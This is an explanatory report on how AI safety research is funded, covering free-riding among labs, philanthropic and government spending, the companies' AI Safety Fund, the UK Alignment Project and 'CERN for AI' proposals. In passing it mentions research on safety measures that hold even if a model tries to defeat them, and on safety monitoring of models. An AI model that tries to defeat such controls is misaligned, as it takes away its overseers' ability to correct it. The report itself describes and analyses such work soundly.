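# Public and Pooled Funding for AI Safety Research

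## Why AI safety research is underfunded

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm by accident, through misuse, or by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It includes alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), tests for dangerous abilities, and tools for seeing what goes on inside a model. Much of this work happens at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes do the rest, funded largely by philanthropists and taxpayers.

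Economists have a standard reason to expect too little AI safety research, which is that people can free-ride on public goods, benefiting from them while leaving others to pay. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that many can use without using it up, and from which non-payers cannot easily be excluded. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI companies, arguing that a company that spends on safety bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to spend too little and hope that others spend more.

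### Which research fits

Some safety research is much closer to a public good than the rest. If a lab publishes a new alignment method, every other lab can use it without leaving less for anyone else. The same is true of a shared test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. But work that stops one company's coding assistant from deleting customers' files makes the product easier to sell, so it partly pays for itself, and the company can keep the technique secret. Until someone leaks or rediscovers it, an unpublished technique like this is what economists call a club good, meaning that its owner can exclude others from using it but it doesn't get used up.

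Whether a safety result becomes a public good depends partly on whether the lab publishes it. The researchers and computing power (compute) needed to produce it are never public goods, because they are scarce and a lab that assigns them to safety takes them from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capability research (building stronger models), safety research and paying customers. Chips used for safety research do not serve customers or advance the next model.

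### An example with four labs

Suppose a research programme costs $100 million. It would save each of four labs $40 million, and it is worth another $500 million to the public in harm avoided. The benefits come to $660 million, more than six times the cost. But a lab that paid for the programme alone would lose $60 million, so no lab does. The outcome for each lab depends on how many of them share the bill:

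| Labs paying | Cost to each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of a lab that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | −$60m | $40m |
| 2 | $50m | −$10m | $40m |
| 3 | $33.3m | $6.7m | $40m |
| 4 | $25m | $15m | (none stays out) |

If all four labs split the cost of the programme, each gains $15 million. If one stays out while the other three pay, the lab that stays out gains $40 million. The other three still come out slightly ahead, so they have some reason to continue without it. Each lab would therefore like to be the one that stays out. But if two try it, the remaining two would lose $10 million each by paying, and the programme would not go ahead. The labs lack a way to hold one another to paying. A contract under which no payment is due until all four have signed would provide one.

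That contract wouldn't help with a more expensive programme. If the cost rose to $200 million, each lab would lose $10 million even if all four paid, so no deal among the labs could fund it. The programme would still be worth more than three times its cost, because most of the benefit goes to the public, which isn't party to the contract. In practice, a government or a philanthropist would have to pay the public's share.

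Two payments are therefore missing, one among the labs and one on behalf of everyone else. A fund financed by the labs alone supplies only the first. Real cases are also more complicated than this example, because labs don't know in advance how much a research programme will save them, and because they compete, so a lab that pays its share also cuts its rivals' costs.

### Finding a method and getting every lab to use it

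Funding safety research and getting labs to apply the results are separate problems. The economist Scott Barrett classified global public goods by how separate efforts combine, and *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace 2016), written for the research group AI Impacts, applied his scheme to AI. A best-shot good depends on the single largest or most successful effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe. A weakest-link good depends on whoever contributes least. A disease survives as long as one country fails to stamp it out. Other goods in the taxonomy depend on the total of all efforts, on everyone holding back from something, or on everyone choosing the same standard. Agreements about weakest-link goods are often hard to enforce, while those about best-shot goods usually are not.

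Grace classed the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system as a best-shot good, and expected governments to make a substantial attempt at it if they were not racing one another. Grace thought it would be harder to get states not to seize the benefits for themselves. The essay assumed, wrongly so far, that governments would build the systems, but its classification of the control problem doesn't depend on that. Blomquist and colleagues similarly suggest the best-shot model for advances such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) and the weakest-link model for basic safeguards and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI.

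Discovering a safety method is closer to a best-shot good, since one good team may be enough and money can fund that team. Getting every lab to use the method is closer to a weakest-link good, and research grants help less there because a method that is free to read about may be expensive to run. Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure that its safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. That overhead is an operating cost, and a rival that skips the monitoring can use the compute for something else. Research can still help by making safeguards cheaper to run, but funding could solve the discovery problem completely and still leave a careless lab not using the methods.

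### The case for and against the label

Blomquist and fifteen co-authors from British, American, Chinese and other institutions set out what governments would gain and lose by treating AI safety as a global public good, though not every co-author endorses every point. In favour of the label, they argue that markets and single governments will provide too little of a global public good, which supports public investment and coordination between states. They also cite precedents for sharing costs in climate policy and public health. Some states may have so much at stake that they would gain from paying for safety even if nobody else contributed.

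The paper's main objection to the label is that calling safety everyone's concern could let the companies and states that build the most advanced systems avoid responsibility. There are only a handful of them, so people can currently identify who is responsible. The label could also discourage companies from investing, since they would bear the development costs but have to share their advances. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their access to the technology.

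Another reason is that some safety work also makes models more capable, which the paper calls the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for interpreting a model's inner workings may improve oversight but also help someone build a stronger and riskier system, so a government may hesitate to share them with a competitor. Companies can also exploit the overlap by describing ordinary capability work as safety. According to the paper, testing protocols, incident response, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms can be separated fairly cleanly from capability work, but alignment research, reliability and methods for supervising very capable models cannot.

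Labs have their own reason to fund safety work that also improves their products, so outside money is less necessary for it. Publishing that work is also riskier. The case for public or philanthropic money looks strongest for safety research that can be separated from product improvement. However, the research that can't be separated may include some of the most important work, and commercial interest won't necessarily lead a lab to pursue the parts that matter for safety.

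### What funders and labs spend

No one publishes a reliable total for safety research funding. Philanthropy is the best-documented part. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, combines public grant lists and funders' announcements with its compiler's best guesses. Its clearly dated entries for 2025 total about $540 million, of which $400 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The expected sums for 2026 total nearly $1.8 billion.

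That second number is a rough estimate. The $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from doubling its first-half giving. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. The foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so calling its grants "outside money" is questionable. Some grants may be counted twice, and the totals include policy work and training as well as research. Even so, funding has grown. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites earlier estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and $40 million from the effective altruism movement alone in 2019.

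Governments also fund AI safety research. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of funding and publication data, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. If it was still larger in 2025, outside funding passed $1 billion that year, although the two sources may not count the same things.

The labs' own spending on safety is the largest unknown. The research group Epoch AI divides AI companies' expenses into research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, with no separate category for safety. The most useful disclosure so far is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes how the company allocates its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research and development compute went to safety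 work between July 13 and 20, 2026.

That figure covers one company for one week, excludes salaries, and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define capabilities activities in a way that would hold up against companies relabelling their work. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track what really improves capabilities.

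Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on training models. Six percent of $4.1 billion is around $250 million. This estimate is very rough and unreliable, because it applies a share from one week in 2026 to spending in 2025. Still, it suggests that one lab's internal safety compute could be worth nearly half of what philanthropists gave to the whole field in 2025. If so, a small change in labs' safety spending could matter as much as a large new grant programme.

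Six percent is low by the standards people have proposed. Gan assumes that a lab going at full speed uses 5 percent of its compute for safety and 50 percent for capability research, so safety gets about 9 percent of the research total. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to align superintelligent systems over four years. A 2024 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These shares have different denominators, so they aren't exactly comparable.

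### How much would be worth spending

The best-known attempt to say what society should spend is Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a society that faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years and can spend part of its income beforehand to reduce that risk. At the best level of spending,

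s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries deliberately low numbers: an η of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a V of 180, which follows from the $10 million that US agencies typically place on a life. The product is 1.8 percent, so spending a little under 2 percent of income would already be justified.

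The full model's baseline keeps the 1 percent risk and gives no weight to future generations. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Halving the initial risk lowers optimal spending to 8.3 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the main assumptions from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs.

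In a third of the runs, though, the optimal amount of spending was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. The second condition is more worrying because nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety work lowers the risk of extinction, so Jones assumes a range. The model also doesn't specify what the money buys. "Mitigation" could include slowing AI down as well as research, much as Jones's comparison with Covid-19 counts lost economic output as spending.

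Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid the danger, even at the low end of expert risk estimates, and they call underinvestment in safety research "colossal". But their calculation assumes that this sacrifice would guarantee a good outcome. Whether funding research can achieve that is still an open question.

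One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) notes in a Stanford business school article on Jones's work. Philanthropic spending expected for 2026 is less than a hundredth of that. Even if governments and labs spent ten times as much as philanthropists, the total would still be far below $310 billion. The evidence that society spends too little is therefore fairly good, provided safety work does any appreciable good, but there is almost no evidence that research could usefully absorb $310 billion.

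People disagree about how to address the shortfall. Some think grants and public institutes, such as the industry-backed AI Safety Fund and the government AI safety institutes, can fill the gap. Others think only a "CERN for AI", a large joint laboratory funded by several states, can do work on the necessary scale. A third view is that outside money partly replaces what labs would have spent anyway, an effect called crowding out.

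## The case for grants and public institutes

Supporters of grants and public institutes argue that outside money pays for research that no single lab has a reason to fund. It also lets people who don't work for a lab do the research, which matters most for testing. A lab that designs tests for its own models can make the tests too easy, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

Other institutions now use some of the safety research done by outside teams. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples from the funder's own grants. One is Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators now run on frontier models before release. Another is early work by the nonprofit Redwood Research on safety measures that still hold if a model tries to defeat them, which the UK's AI Security Institute now studies too. These examples show that a small outside team can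 produce work that other institutions use, but they don't show how often grants succeed, because a funder naturally picks its best cases. The amount of this work depends on who funds it, and companies, philanthropists and governments have spent very different amounts.

### The companies' AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) put the initial commitments at over $10 million and said the founders expected more from other partners. The money was for independent researchers, mainly to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, would administer the fund.

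The fund has hardly grown since then. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives its size as $12 million. The first round of grants paid $4 million to 12 recipients. The second paid a little over $5.2 million to 11, chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund requested those proposals in late 2024 but didn't make the awards until November 2025. In between, the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. Less than $3 million remains, even before administrative costs, and the Forum has reserved it for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks.

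These are tiny sums for the companies involved. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI alone takes in $12 million in a little over two hours, and the $12 million in funding includes the philanthropists' share.

The fund has still paid for useful work, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes it as 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. Help with these problems matters because a beginner can find a published method but may not know what to do when it fails. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which specialists and skilled forecasters estimated that an AI system that matched top virologists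 on certain troubleshooting tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Frontier models reached some of those capabilities within months of the survey.

The test is clearly a public good, since safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. But the companies' fund may not have been necessary. Coefficient Giving supported LAB-Bench, another test that evaluators use for biological risks, so a philanthropist might have paid for this one too.

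Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024 and have seats on its board, but neither is listed as a supporter of the fund. A voluntary pool, like the four labs splitting a bill, lets a company that arrives late use the results without contributing. The companies that paid first then have less reason to pay again. This may help explain why the fund stayed so close to its starting size, although the amounts are so small that cost can hardly have deterred anyone. It's also possible that nobody pressed the members for more.

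Amazon and Meta may have given to the fund even though the list doesn't name them. It names much the same backers as the 2023 announcement, so it may leave out later or smaller contributions. Amazon's cloud business has supported the British government's Alignment Project, a similar pool whose listed funders don't include Google. Meta is on neither list. The Forum could remove the doubt by making a payment to the fund a condition of membership. Its published membership criteria include a record of safety and an intention to contribute to the Forum, but don't mention the fund.

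### Philanthropic grants

Philanthropists give far more. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in the whole of the previous year. (The funder bulletin's higher figure for 2025, $400 million, comes from adding up the public grants of two Coefficient funds.)

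The grants are also larger and faster than those from the companies' fund. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and is 13 times the size of the whole AI Safety Fund. Coefficient took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve another grant, $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. This speed carries some risk. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, so if both misjudge a project, there may be nobody else to catch the mistake.

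Coefficient now says staff time is its main constraint, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. Irving's career shows how scarce those people are, since he was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute when it launched the Alignment Project in 2025. A grant that moves a senior researcher from one public-interest body to another adds less than its size suggests, unless the new organisation also trains people or lets them do work they couldn't do before.

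In October 2025, though, Coefficient was asking for more donors. It claimed that it could typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Marginal grants are the last ones a funder makes, after it has funded the options it likes best. Good Ventures turns down some strong opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups, which other donors can still fund. Many grantees also want to limit how much of their money comes from any one source. A group that will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures can accept another $1 million from Good Ventures for every $1 million it raises elsewhere.

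Good Ventures would probably have given its $1 million to someone else, so that arrangement doesn't double the new donor's impact. It adds only the difference in value between the two uses. Coefficient's argument is stronger for policy work than for research, because a European policy group benefits from having European funders, whereas the result of an experiment doesn't depend on the donor's nationality or politics. The 2-to-5 range is Coefficient's own judgement, given without a calculation in an article meant to attract donors. It predates the growth in spending in 2026, which may have changed the kind of grant that additional money would fund. The claim is a good reason for a new donor to ask for advice, but it is weak evidence about the value of research grants in general.

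A separate argument for having more than one donor is that the field depends heavily on Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient staff, puts Good Ventures' expected AI grants in 2026 at around $1 billion. That would be more than half of the philanthropic money expected in the field that year. If the couple lost their fortune or changed their minds, many organisations would have to shrink at once. Even if neither happens, a project that one team of grantmakers dislikes may have few other sources of funding. Coefficient has admitted that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was supporting some of that work in the meantime.

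Counting funds overstates the number of independent donors, because some funds share donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and helped pay for the AI Safety Fund. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a fund that launched in 2026 and expects to give about $20 million that year.

Large new funding arrived in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which is affiliated with an AI developer, gave nothing in 2025 and is now one of the biggest funders. Longview Philanthropy's expected total is nearly six times the $60 million it directed in 2025. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic plans to increase its funding from $30 million to $100 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in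 2025, but that total covers all its causes, including global health. If the 2026 estimates hold, Coefficient's share of AI safety philanthropy will fall from about three-quarters to a little over half.

AI safety still receives little philanthropic funding compared with other causes. Coefficient estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. The same climate figure would be five to eight times the amount that donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

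### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests the most powerful models before their release, does its own safety research and funds outside researchers through grants. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff. DSIT's spending plans gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, so inflation would have reduced the real value of its budget. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million ($161 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If the government spreads the new money evenly from 2026/27 to 2029/30, the institute will have £90 million a year.

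Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The center tests models under voluntary agreements with labs and works on standards for measuring what models can do. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget. Even before its latest increase, Britain had planned to spend about eight times as much, £60 million a year.

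The UK pays to test models that mostly come from American companies, and every government can use any method AISI publishes. Other countries may be free-riding on Britain, but low spending by one agency doesn't prove it, because governments also fund safety research through universities and security agencies. The benefits to Britain include early knowledge of what the models can do and influence over how others test them, which may make the institute worth funding even if no other state contributes. Some states have paid towards British-led work, most clearly through the Alignment Project.

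AISI launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the first partners. Australia's institute, Microsoft and OpenAI joined later, and by February 2026 total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The announcements don't give the Canadian or Australian share, so we can't tell from them whether the costs were shared fairly.

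The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a funding round that drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff scored every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and would average £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to them. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit building an AI system with a component trained to have as little agency as possible. Another went to economists, including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

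Fewer than one application in 13 succeeded. Many of the other 740 or more may have been weak or off the subject, so the 41 proposals that were shortlisted and then rejected are a better guide to unmet demand. Funding all 41 at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million, and some presumably failed on merit. This call for proposals could therefore have used more money, but perhaps tens of millions of pounds more rather than billions. Larger or longer grants might have drawn more ambitious proposals, and the institute has said that the funders may consider higher-value projects in future.

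The project also shows how unreliable this kind of funding can be. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute later said on its website for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants. Researchers who leave secure jobs for this work, and universities deciding whether to hire in the field, need to know that money will still be there in three years, and one successful round doesn't assure them of that.

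One of AISI's smaller grant schemes, the Challenge Fund, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, asks applicants to propose research that would not happen without the money. This is the right test for outside funding in general, but it's difficult to enforce because applicants know which answer is expected.

### Gifts from companies and independence

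Companies now help fund many of the public programmes as well. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. Amazon offered the project up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and Anthropic and Microsoft gave amounts that the government hasn't specified in its announcements.

In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia made a much larger gift, pledging computing worth $250 million for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that the company will provide $50 million a year for five years through British cloud firms. The recipients include Imperial College London and research labs led by Oxford and University College London. The annual amount is more than 60 percent of AISI's original yearly budget. But EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million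 in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) points out that the gift is computing capacity, not grant money, so it can't pay researchers' salaries. Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026) found that Imperial had given no details of the projects or departments that would benefit.

In the same month, the Treasury announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and won't evaluate its donors' products. But the government that accepts these credits also runs the institute that tests both companies' models.

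How much this matters depends partly on who chooses the projects. The Alignment Project has some protection because a company pays into a shared fund and AISI's process selects the projects. The AI Safety Fund has less protection than it used to. Company experts sat on its advisory committee from the start, but the Meridian Institute acted as an intermediary between the donors and the grantees. Now the Forum manages the fund directly, and every board member listed in the Forum's annual report works for a member company. The researchers are still independent, but the industry they study has more control over which questions get funded.

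Donors can influence research without asking for anything or suppressing any findings, because a research group that hopes for another gift has a reason not to propose studies that would annoy the donor. A group funded by Nvidia might avoid studying whether governments should limit sales of advanced chips, and one funded by an AI lab might avoid studying whether the lab's latest model was safe to release.

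Gifts in kind can make this dependence worse. A team can't use credits for one company's models to run a rival's for comparison, and if it builds its experiments around the credits, it may have to start again when they run out. The credits also cost the company less than their stated value if that value is based on what customers would pay. Recipients are much safer with cash that a company commits for several years to a body it doesn't run.

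Public money doesn't fully solve the problem, because a tester also needs access to the models. AISI advertises its priority access to top models as a benefit of working there, but a lab can withdraw that access where no law requires it. Still, taxes fund the institute, so it would keep its budget if every company stopped giving. In that case, the Alignment Project would lose at least a fifth of its money, and the AI Safety Fund, with so little left, would depend on philanthropists to refill it.

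## The case for one large joint laboratory

Most grants for safety research buy very little computing power. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, estimated in *CERN for AI* (2024) that Nvidia's GB200, a leading AI chip package, cost about €65,000. At that price, the average Alignment Project grant would buy fewer than ten, and the companies' entire AI Safety Fund fewer than 200. *CERN for AI* proposes that Europe build a laboratory with 200,000.

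Researchers can rent chips, and plenty of useful work needs only a few. But some experiments need many more because they involve training very large models or examining their internals. Others need the weights of a frontier model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies guard these closely, so a larger grant wouldn't get researchers access to them.

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want states to buy computing power and negotiate access jointly. Twelve European countries founded the original CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, by treaty in 1954. Each member state's share of the budget depends on its national income. According to *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), members commit for at least seven years and can in theory leave after that. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the European research confederation CAIRNE, credit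 the treaty with making CERN's funding stable enough for projects that take decades. By contrast, the companies behind the AI Safety Fund had no obligation to pay again after meeting their first commitments.

But a treaty binds only the states that sign it. Any country can read CERN's published physics without paying, so a joint AI laboratory would need to offer its members something that non-members don't get.

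### Three proposals with the same name

People use the name "CERN for AI" for quite different institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) examines a laboratory that would do only safety research. CFG wants a European public laboratory that would also build its own frontier models. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2023 paper who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to merge their leading projects into one.

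| Proposal | Who would pay | Free-riding it would end | Free-riding that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | Governments, perhaps with labs and nonprofits | Member states leaving safety research to one another | Labs and non-members using the results without paying |
| Public laboratory with its own models | The EU, member countries and private partners | Member states leaving research and computing costs to one another | Labs and non-members using whatever safety work it publishes |
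| Merger of leading projects | The companies and countries that join | Labs leaving safety research to their rivals | Companies and countries outside the merger |

A merger would end free-riding among the labs because one organisation would pay for the research and receive all the savings. In the earlier example, a $100 million programme saves each of four labs $40 million. A merged lab could save up to $160 million, so it would fund the programme without a contract. The $200 million version would still need outside money.

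### A laboratory for safety research only

Ho and colleagues call their version the AI Safety Project. It would have its own engineers and a large amount of compute, and would get access to models through agreements with the leading developers. They hope its prestige would attract good researchers who don't currently work on safety. They expect the British and American governments, AI labs and nonprofits to start it, with more countries joining later. The project would publish its safety findings, but members could own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

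The authors add that the project need not be an intergovernmental body. Without a treaty, it could probably start sooner and include companies more easily, but it would lose binding contributions, its main advantage over a voluntary fund.

Access to models is one of the two main obstacles Ho and colleagues discuss. A researcher with close access could copy a model's weights, imitate the model by collecting its outputs, or work out how the company built it. The company could then lose its most valuable asset, and dangerous technology could spread. They suggest limiting membership, dividing up sensitive information and controlling how researchers use the models.

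They also point out that different kinds of research need different access. A team can test a model for dangerous abilities through the same interface that customers use. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest model. These differences make the access problem more manageable, and a laboratory could also study open models, whose weights anyone can download. It would still struggle to investigate a problem that appears only in the strongest private models.

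The other obstacle is staffing. If safety researchers leave the labs to join the project, fewer of them will work where companies build the models, and those who leave may understand the models less well. Ho and colleagues suggest letting people hold posts at both. They don't conclude whether the project would be the best way to advance safety research, and their caution deserves weight because several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI and knew what the companies would be giving up.

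### The European plan

CFG's laboratory would aim to develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and to speed up useful applications. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Juijn and colleagues' detailed estimate is €31.5 billion, of which €24.5 billion is for chips, the connections between them, and buildings. Another €4.5 billion would pay for 3,000 staff at an average cost of €500,000 each per year. The rest would cover energy and other running costs.

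Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to reserve at least a quarter of its compute and staff spending for foundational research, such as interpretability and systems with mathematical guarantees. They warn that resources might otherwise shift towards work that produces quicker results. A quarter of the whole budget would be about €2.6 billion a year, more than philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026. However, their definition of foundational research includes work on better reasoning, which also makes models more capable, and the other three-quarters could go to scaling up models, applications and hardware. Someone who cared only about safety would do better to fund the foundational research directly, unless the researchers have to build frontier models to study them.

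Under the plan, representatives of the member countries would sit on the board and decide strategy. Countries that paid more could have more votes, and major decisions would need a large majority. An executive director would run the laboratory from day to day. Companies could advise the laboratory but would not control it. The founding members would include Canada as well as European countries such as Britain and Switzerland.

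The laboratory would have two security tiers. Most research would take place in the lower tier, which would be fairly open and have basic protection against hackers. The upper tier would hold models that had exceeded set risk thresholds, along with sensitive work such as cyberdefence. Its protection would have to stop criminal gangs and, at the higher end, most attacks by leading state-level hackers. Countries with partial membership would have access only to the lower tier.

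Companies could contribute money at the start, or fund particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property. Juijn and colleagues expect that a large share of the capital could come from business, but want the laboratory to screen its backers because some might put speed ahead of trustworthiness. The laboratory would also license its models and rent out spare chips. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, suggest paying dividends to participating companies and countries. Dividends would reduce the incentive to free-ride, since outsiders wouldn't receive them. But they would also depend on selling AI products, which would expose the laboratory to some of the commercial pressure its supporters want it to avoid.

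CFG recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for public-private research, because it would be faster to set up than a new treaty. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it has been much slower at hiring. EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023, which Petropoulos and colleagues blame partly on restrictive rules it chose for itself. Hiring that slowly would be a serious problem for an organisation that needs 3,000 people in a very competitive market.

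Hoos and Irgens would reject parts of this design because they attribute CERN's success to its treaty, its purely public funding and its independence from both industry and the Commission. CFG gives up some of these protections to start quickly and raise more money. Speed matters in AI, but a laboratory without long-term commitments could lose its funding just as its first chips became obsolete. Petropoulos and colleagues recognise this danger and want multi-year commitments like CERN's.

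### What Europe has funded

The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since compared its planned "gigafactories" (large AI computing centres) and its AI for Science programme to CERN. Hoos and Irgens, writing in Science|Business, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They object that the gigafactories are spread across Europe and that AI for Science is largely a bundle of research grants. The Centre for Future Generations is more hopeful about RAISE, the Commission's planned Resource for AI Science in Europe. It thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a real CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well.

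The large sums that European governments announced in 2026 are not all firm commitments. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories worth €30 billion, close to the cost of CFG's plan, but *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) found only about €1 billion in firm commitments. In September, 19 countries launched an industrial AI project that they expect to receive more than €10 billion (Krempl, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, 2026). *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (CNA, 2026) describes a still larger fund announced in November. That fund depends on private investors, and *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026) argues that the EU tends to miss its targets when it relies on private money.

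On December 2, the French presidency announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), a public-private initiative for "sovereign" European AI research and the closest thing yet to a joint laboratory (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, EFAI will work on frontier models, with initial funding of over €1 billion, and should open in the second quarter of 2027. The initial funding is about 3 percent of CFG's budget, but it may grow.

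All of these programmes aim mainly to make Europe more competitive or less dependent on American and Chinese technology. They show that European states will pool money for AI, but they are much weaker evidence that states will do so for safety. EFAI could still do a lot of safety research, but without something like CFG's 25 percent rule, that work would have to compete with the pressure to catch up.

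### Merging the leading projects

Brundage's coalition would start small and add members over time. It would first develop highly secure chips and data centres, then work on safety and agree on a plan for building stronger systems. It would scale AI far beyond human abilities and share the benefits around the world only after these steps. Security comes first because a coalition that pooled its most powerful technology before it had good security would attract thieves.

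Brundage gives two practical reasons for merging projects. Today the best security engineer and the best safety researcher can each help only one project, which may not be the one with the most capable model. A single project with a large lead could also slow down when it needed more time for safety, because smaller rivals couldn't catch up even by neglecting safety. A laboratory that only published safety research would not give the companies this extra time.

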